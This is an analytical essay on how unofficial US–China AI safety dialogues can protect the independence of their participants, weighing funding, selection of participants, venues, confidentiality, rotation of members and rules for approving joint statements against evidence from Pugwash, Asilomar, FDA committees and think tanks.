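*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) gives detailed advice to organisers of unofficial talks that include both American and Chinese participants. It draws on past meetings about dangerous technologies, writing about track two, and its authors' experience of AI policy. Its main historical case is the Pugwash Conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons from 1957. It also uses the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering and a series of AI ethics workshops that began in 2019.

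They acknowledge the weaknesses of this method. Their search for past cases was not systematic, and the two handbooks they used for track two deal mostly with violent conflict. Few Chinese scientists took part in Pugwash, and only 12 of the 139 participants at Asilomar came from institutions in countries that were not American allies. The three had little experience of AI safety dialogues and could not compare dialogues that followed a rule with dialogues that didn't.

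They also wanted dialogues to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, and valued independent views as a means to that rather than as the goal. Their report came out in October 2023, the month of the first IDAIS meeting, which Heide had helped to set up before he co-founded the Safe AI Forum. If IDAIS does well by following the report's advice, that is weak evidence for the advice, because Heide helped to shape both.

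### Mixed and disclosed funding

When a dialogue has several funders, none of them can easily punish it for a statement. If the dialogue discloses who its funders are, readers can be more sceptical of a text that suits those funders.

Peter Jones runs unofficial dialogues from the University of Ottawa and wrote one of the two handbooks. In *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (Global Brief, 2015), he writes that conveners must refuse money that comes with conditions, be open about who is paying, and tell funders that the participants have to approve of how the process runs. Jones thinks that conveners who act as someone's agent soon become known for it and can't continue. That may be so, but a convener's reputation won't suffer from influence that nobody notices.

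Private money can also damage a dialogue. Guest and colleagues note that Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its funding came from the industrialist Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as biased towards communism. They recommend funding from foundations that have no ties to a political party and no reputation for being strongly hawkish or dovish.

Kaye recommends that dialogues raise some money locally, even a symbolic amount, so that people in the region regard the talks as their own. In China this advice could work against independence, because a local funder able to give a substantial amount probably has links to the state. A symbolic contribution may be better there, since the dialogue could continue without it.

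The best evidence for mixing funders comes from American drug regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts, some of whom have financial ties to drug companies, to vote on drugs. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, compared members' ties with their votes. Members who sat on advisory boards only for the company whose drug was under review had about five times the odds of voting in its favour as members with no ties. If a member with no ties had a 50 per cent chance of voting for a drug, a member who advised only that company would have a chance of about 83 per cent.

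Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias. Pham-Kanter put their odds at 1.16 times those of unconnected members, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These figures don't prove that money changed anyone's vote, because a company may invite experts who already like its drugs. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, a study of the same FDA committees, found a weaker effect. Members with conflicts were only slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, and less likely under a broader one. Members' level of expertise and other characteristics explained their votes better than conflicts did.

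Mixing money from two rival governments would not protect a dialogue's independence on subjects that both governments want left undiscussed, which may include their own armed forces. This limits the comparison with an expert who has ties to two rival companies, since those companies usually want the expert to vote in opposite ways.

Research on central banks is closer to the situation of state-employed experts. Economists at central banks reported larger effects of quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds to stimulate the economy, on output and inflation than university economists did. According to the Cato Institute's summary of this research, the central bankers who reported larger effects also tended to have better careers afterwards, especially if they were senior. Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, worry that the statistical method behind the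 comparison may have distorted the results. The difference may also arise because central bankers know more about the policy. If the career effect is real, though, an employer can influence conclusions without giving orders, because staff can see who gets promoted.

Think tanks are the closest of these cases to dialogues, but the evidence about them is the weakest. In *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, Egeland and Pelopidas examined the funding of 45 leading foreign-policy think tanks and interviewed analysts and grant managers. All 45 acknowledged receiving money from nuclear weapons contractors, from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, or from both. One analyst said a project had ended after a major funder intervened. Most of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves. A grant manager at a company involved in making nuclear weapon systems said the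 company hoped think tanks would hesitate to say anything that might harm its interests.

*No such thing as a free donation?*, the academic article behind this account, concludes that such funding has "real effects on intellectual freedom". But every think tank in the sample took the money, so there was no comparison group, and most did not disclose how much they received. The conclusion therefore depends on what people said in interviews.

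None of these studies covers track-two dialogues, and there seems to be no comparable measurement of them. Egeland and Pelopidas, who studied think tanks, believe that funders have most influence when they choose which subjects and institutes to support, and neither disclosure nor a ban on conditions prevents that. A convener could ask donors to fund a series before the participants choose its subjects, though fewer donors would probably agree to this.

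### Inviting individuals

A ministry that chooses the delegation can leave out an expert it objects to, but if the convener invites that expert by name, the ministry has to refuse permission or put pressure on them. CSCAP let national committees choose participants, so its members' freedom varied by committee.

Inviting individuals doesn't guarantee new ideas. Kaye points out that people outside government may have grown up with the same assumptions as officials, including the belief that one country's gain must be the other's loss. Some participants also leave with a worse opinion of the other side. One Israeli began to doubt the value of dialogues after a heated exchange with an Egyptian about nuclear weapons.

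Retired senior officials are a common compromise. Jones values them because serving officials trust them, they know how decisions get made, and they no longer have to defend a policy. But there aren't many of them, and they tend to think alike. Jones accepts Kraft's autonomy dilemma and offers no solution to it. He advises conveners to keep it in mind and to stop discussions from turning into an exchange of official positions.

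Guest and colleagues want participants who are well connected and ready to look beyond official positions. Few people in a state-run system can be both, at least in front of foreigners. It may be easier to invite some people who are well connected and others who are ready to look beyond official positions.

When the convener chooses the participants, the selection reflects its preferences instead of the ministry's. Guest, Aird and Heide recommend inviting people who are keen to make AI safer, which helps a meeting run well but leaves out informed sceptics. They also suggest inviting people with different opinions of the other country. A convener could also invite people with different opinions of AI risk, but this would lead to more argument and a shorter joint text.

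### Third-country members and venues

In a meeting of two delegations, it is obvious when a member disagrees with their own side. Participants from other countries make the sides less distinct, and they can raise a criticism that a Chinese or American participant would rather not raise first. Guest and colleagues also expect their presence to make the rivalry between China and the United States less prominent and to protect participants from the accusation of dealing privately with an adversary.

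Neutral experts are hard to find. Of the ten countries that had published the most AI research by 2022, India was the only one apart from China and the United States that was not clearly an American ally. Chinese participants can therefore see an international dialogue as a meeting of Americans and their allies. A convener that invites people from neutral countries to correct this may have to accept less expertise. Each additional country also makes consensus harder.

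A neutral venue helps people attend as well as speak. Visa problems kept some scientists away from Pugwash meetings. Guest, Aird and Heide suggest Singapore or Switzerland, which have fairly good relations with both powers. But a host government can have aims of its own.

### Private remarks and public names

Besides applying the Chatham House Rule, some conveners keep the list of participants secret. Kaye found that leaks to the press had ended some Middle Eastern dialogues and put participants' careers at risk. According to Guest and colleagues, President Johnson's administration avoided Pugwash in the 1960s because it feared being accused of mixing with communist stooges.

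Guest, Aird and Heide don't think organisers could hide participants' identities from governments, or that they should try. A secret participant list therefore helps an American who fears hostile press coverage more than a Chinese professor whose university approved the trip.

When the list of participants is secret, readers can't check who paid or employed them, or notice that someone has stopped coming. Asilomar's organisers invited journalists, and the main organiser believed this had made people more willing to accept the scientists' recommendations. Inviting journalists would be hard in a dialogue between rival powers, but a convener can publish the names of those who agree to it and state that the list is incomplete. Readers will probably wonder who else took part.

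### Technical agendas

Participants with state links can often speak more freely about technical questions because their governments have no position on them. Guest, Aird and Heide add that technical questions more often have a right answer, so people can work on them together instead of bargaining. At Asilomar, scientists discussed how to engineer organisms that couldn't survive outside a laboratory. The main organiser thought such problems kept the scientists interested. The US National Institutes of Health later adopted recommendations from the conference.

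Pugwash shows the limits of this approach. Its organisers believed that scientists could set aside their national loyalties, but historians of the conferences found that they couldn't. The belief did help keep the scientists on good terms during periods of hostility.

Technical discussion of AI can also create a security problem, since explaining in detail how to make a model safe may reveal how to make it more powerful. An employer that fears leaks may refuse to let its staff attend. Guest and colleagues suggest prohibiting participants from sharing such details and focusing on concepts. They also advise against spending much time on military uses, because that topic encourages people to think about who will win.

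A technical agenda makes for a calmer meeting, but it also removes many of the occasions when a member might have to contradict a government. The Singapore Consensus is the clearest example. Such an agenda protects experts' independence on the subjects it includes, but provides no evidence of whether they are independent on others.

### Rotating members

New members bring other views and expertise. They also make it harder for a government to rely on a few trusted regulars. But returning members already know the rules and one another, and may say things they wouldn't say to strangers.

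If the convener rotates members often and without explanation, outsiders can't tell whether someone who contradicted a government lost permission to attend or simply finished their turn.

Fixed terms would reduce this problem. The UN panel's members serve for three years, so an early departure would at least be noticeable. A track-two convener could also publish fixed terms, but it could not force a government to let a participant finish one.

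### Publishing a text that some members can't accept

The rules for approving a text determine whether a criticism reaches readers and what they can learn about the people who didn't support it. Suppose a dialogue has twelve members, six each from countries A and B. That size is realistic, since Jones says in To Save the World's *Episode 534 Track Two Diplomacy* that six to eight people a side is usual.

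Their draft contains ten sentences, and everyone accepts the first nine. The tenth says that A's government endangers other countries by letting its companies release powerful AI models without outside tests. Four of the six members from A can't sign that sentence. Three of those four privately agree with it, and the fourth thinks it is wrong.

| Method | What happens to the tenth sentence | What readers learn about the four |
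|---|---|---|
| Consensus | It disappears, or becomes a harmless remark about all countries | Nothing, not even that anyone objected |
| Individual signatures | It stays, and eight people sign the text | Their names are missing, without a reason |
| Co-chairs' summary | It may stay as something "some participants" believed | Nothing |
| Recorded dissent | It stays, with a note of objection | That four members objected, and perhaps their names and reasons |

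Under consensus, one objection would have been enough to keep a sentence out of the statement. Readers who see twelve names under nine mild sentences may conclude that A's experts are satisfied with their government. A similar rule blocked ASEAN-ISIS's statement on Cambodia. Drafters may also leave out a sentence because they know it would be rejected, and then even the meeting's records don't contain it.

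Individual signatures keep the tenth sentence in the statement but expose the two members from A who sign. The four who don't sign also withhold their names from the nine sentences they accept. The convener could get all twelve signatures on those nine by publishing the tenth separately with eight. Readers still won't know why four names are missing, and they won't notice the absence unless the convener publishes an attendance list.

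A co-chairs' summary protects ordinary members best, because only the co-chairs sign it. But one co-chair comes from A, and if the convener picked that co-chair at random from A's six members, he or she has a two-in-three chance of being one of the four. Such a co-chair might agree to report that others had criticized the government, or might refuse to sign even that. Readers also can't tell whether "some participants" in a summary means two people or eleven.

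Recorded dissent gives readers the most information, but some of that information may be false. If four members object to a sentence that three of them believe, readers would count four opponents when there is only one. A neutral note that four members did not join the sentence would at least spare those members from inventing reasons. The International AI Safety Report prints objections with the objector's name, which suits members who want to disagree publicly better than members who are obliged to.

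A secret ballot would reveal that eleven of the twelve members agree with the criticism, which none of the four methods would do. From a vote of eleven to one, A's government could work out that at least five of its six experts had supported the criticism, though not which ones. It could respond by keeping all six at home next time.

A dialogue can also let an author or a chair decide, as the International AI Safety Report does. The tenth sentence then stays if that person wants it. This protects the four well, because they can truthfully tell their superiors that they had no veto. But the sentence no longer shows what the group thinks, and its independence depends on whether the author or chair is free from outside pressure.

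### Does independence cost influence?

Kraft's argument implies that a dialogue loses access to officials as it becomes more independent, but some designs lose more than others. A convener that invites only people without government contacts will have trouble getting officials to listen. A convener loses much less access by naming its funders, publishing members' terms or printing a dissent. It can also keep officials away from the drafting and meet them once the text is finished, as IDAIS did in Beijing and Venice.

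Officials sometimes dislike independent dialogues. George Shultz, US Secretary of State in the 1980s, recalled that he had more than once told his staff to inform a foreign government that the US government had nothing to do with a track-two initiative. Guest and colleagues advise facilitators to make clear that participants represent only themselves. This makes a dialogue less useful for sending messages, but it gives participants some protection if their government dislikes what they said.

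A dialogue may also have influence years later, through the people who took part in it. Iranians and Westerners had discussed Iran's nuclear programme unofficially for years before the 2015 agreement, and some of them later took part in the official talks. Jones doubts the dialogues caused the agreement but is sure they helped prepare for it. He runs such dialogues himself, so he has reason to think well of them. If he is right, participants can be useful later without pleasing current officials.

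The Cold War provides a better argument for including people with state links. Guest, Aird and Heide note that Pugwash gets some of the credit for the ban on most nuclear tests and for the treaty limiting missile defences. Its Soviet participants were closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs. Kaye reports a similar claim about the Dartmouth Conference, another US–Soviet series, whose ideas about shared security may have reached Mikhail Gorbachev because Soviet members attended regularly. These cases support inviting people with state links, but they don't show that governments should approve the text.

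Nobody knows how much influence a dialogue loses when it becomes more independent. Founders Pledge complains that public discussions of track two often praise "building trust" without explaining how trust changes what states do. The loss probably depends on what the dialogue is for. If its members carry messages between governments, they need their governments' confidence more than they need independence. If they publish a joint warning to show each country that the other's experts are worried, it will persuade few people abroad who think one side's experts had no choice but to join it.
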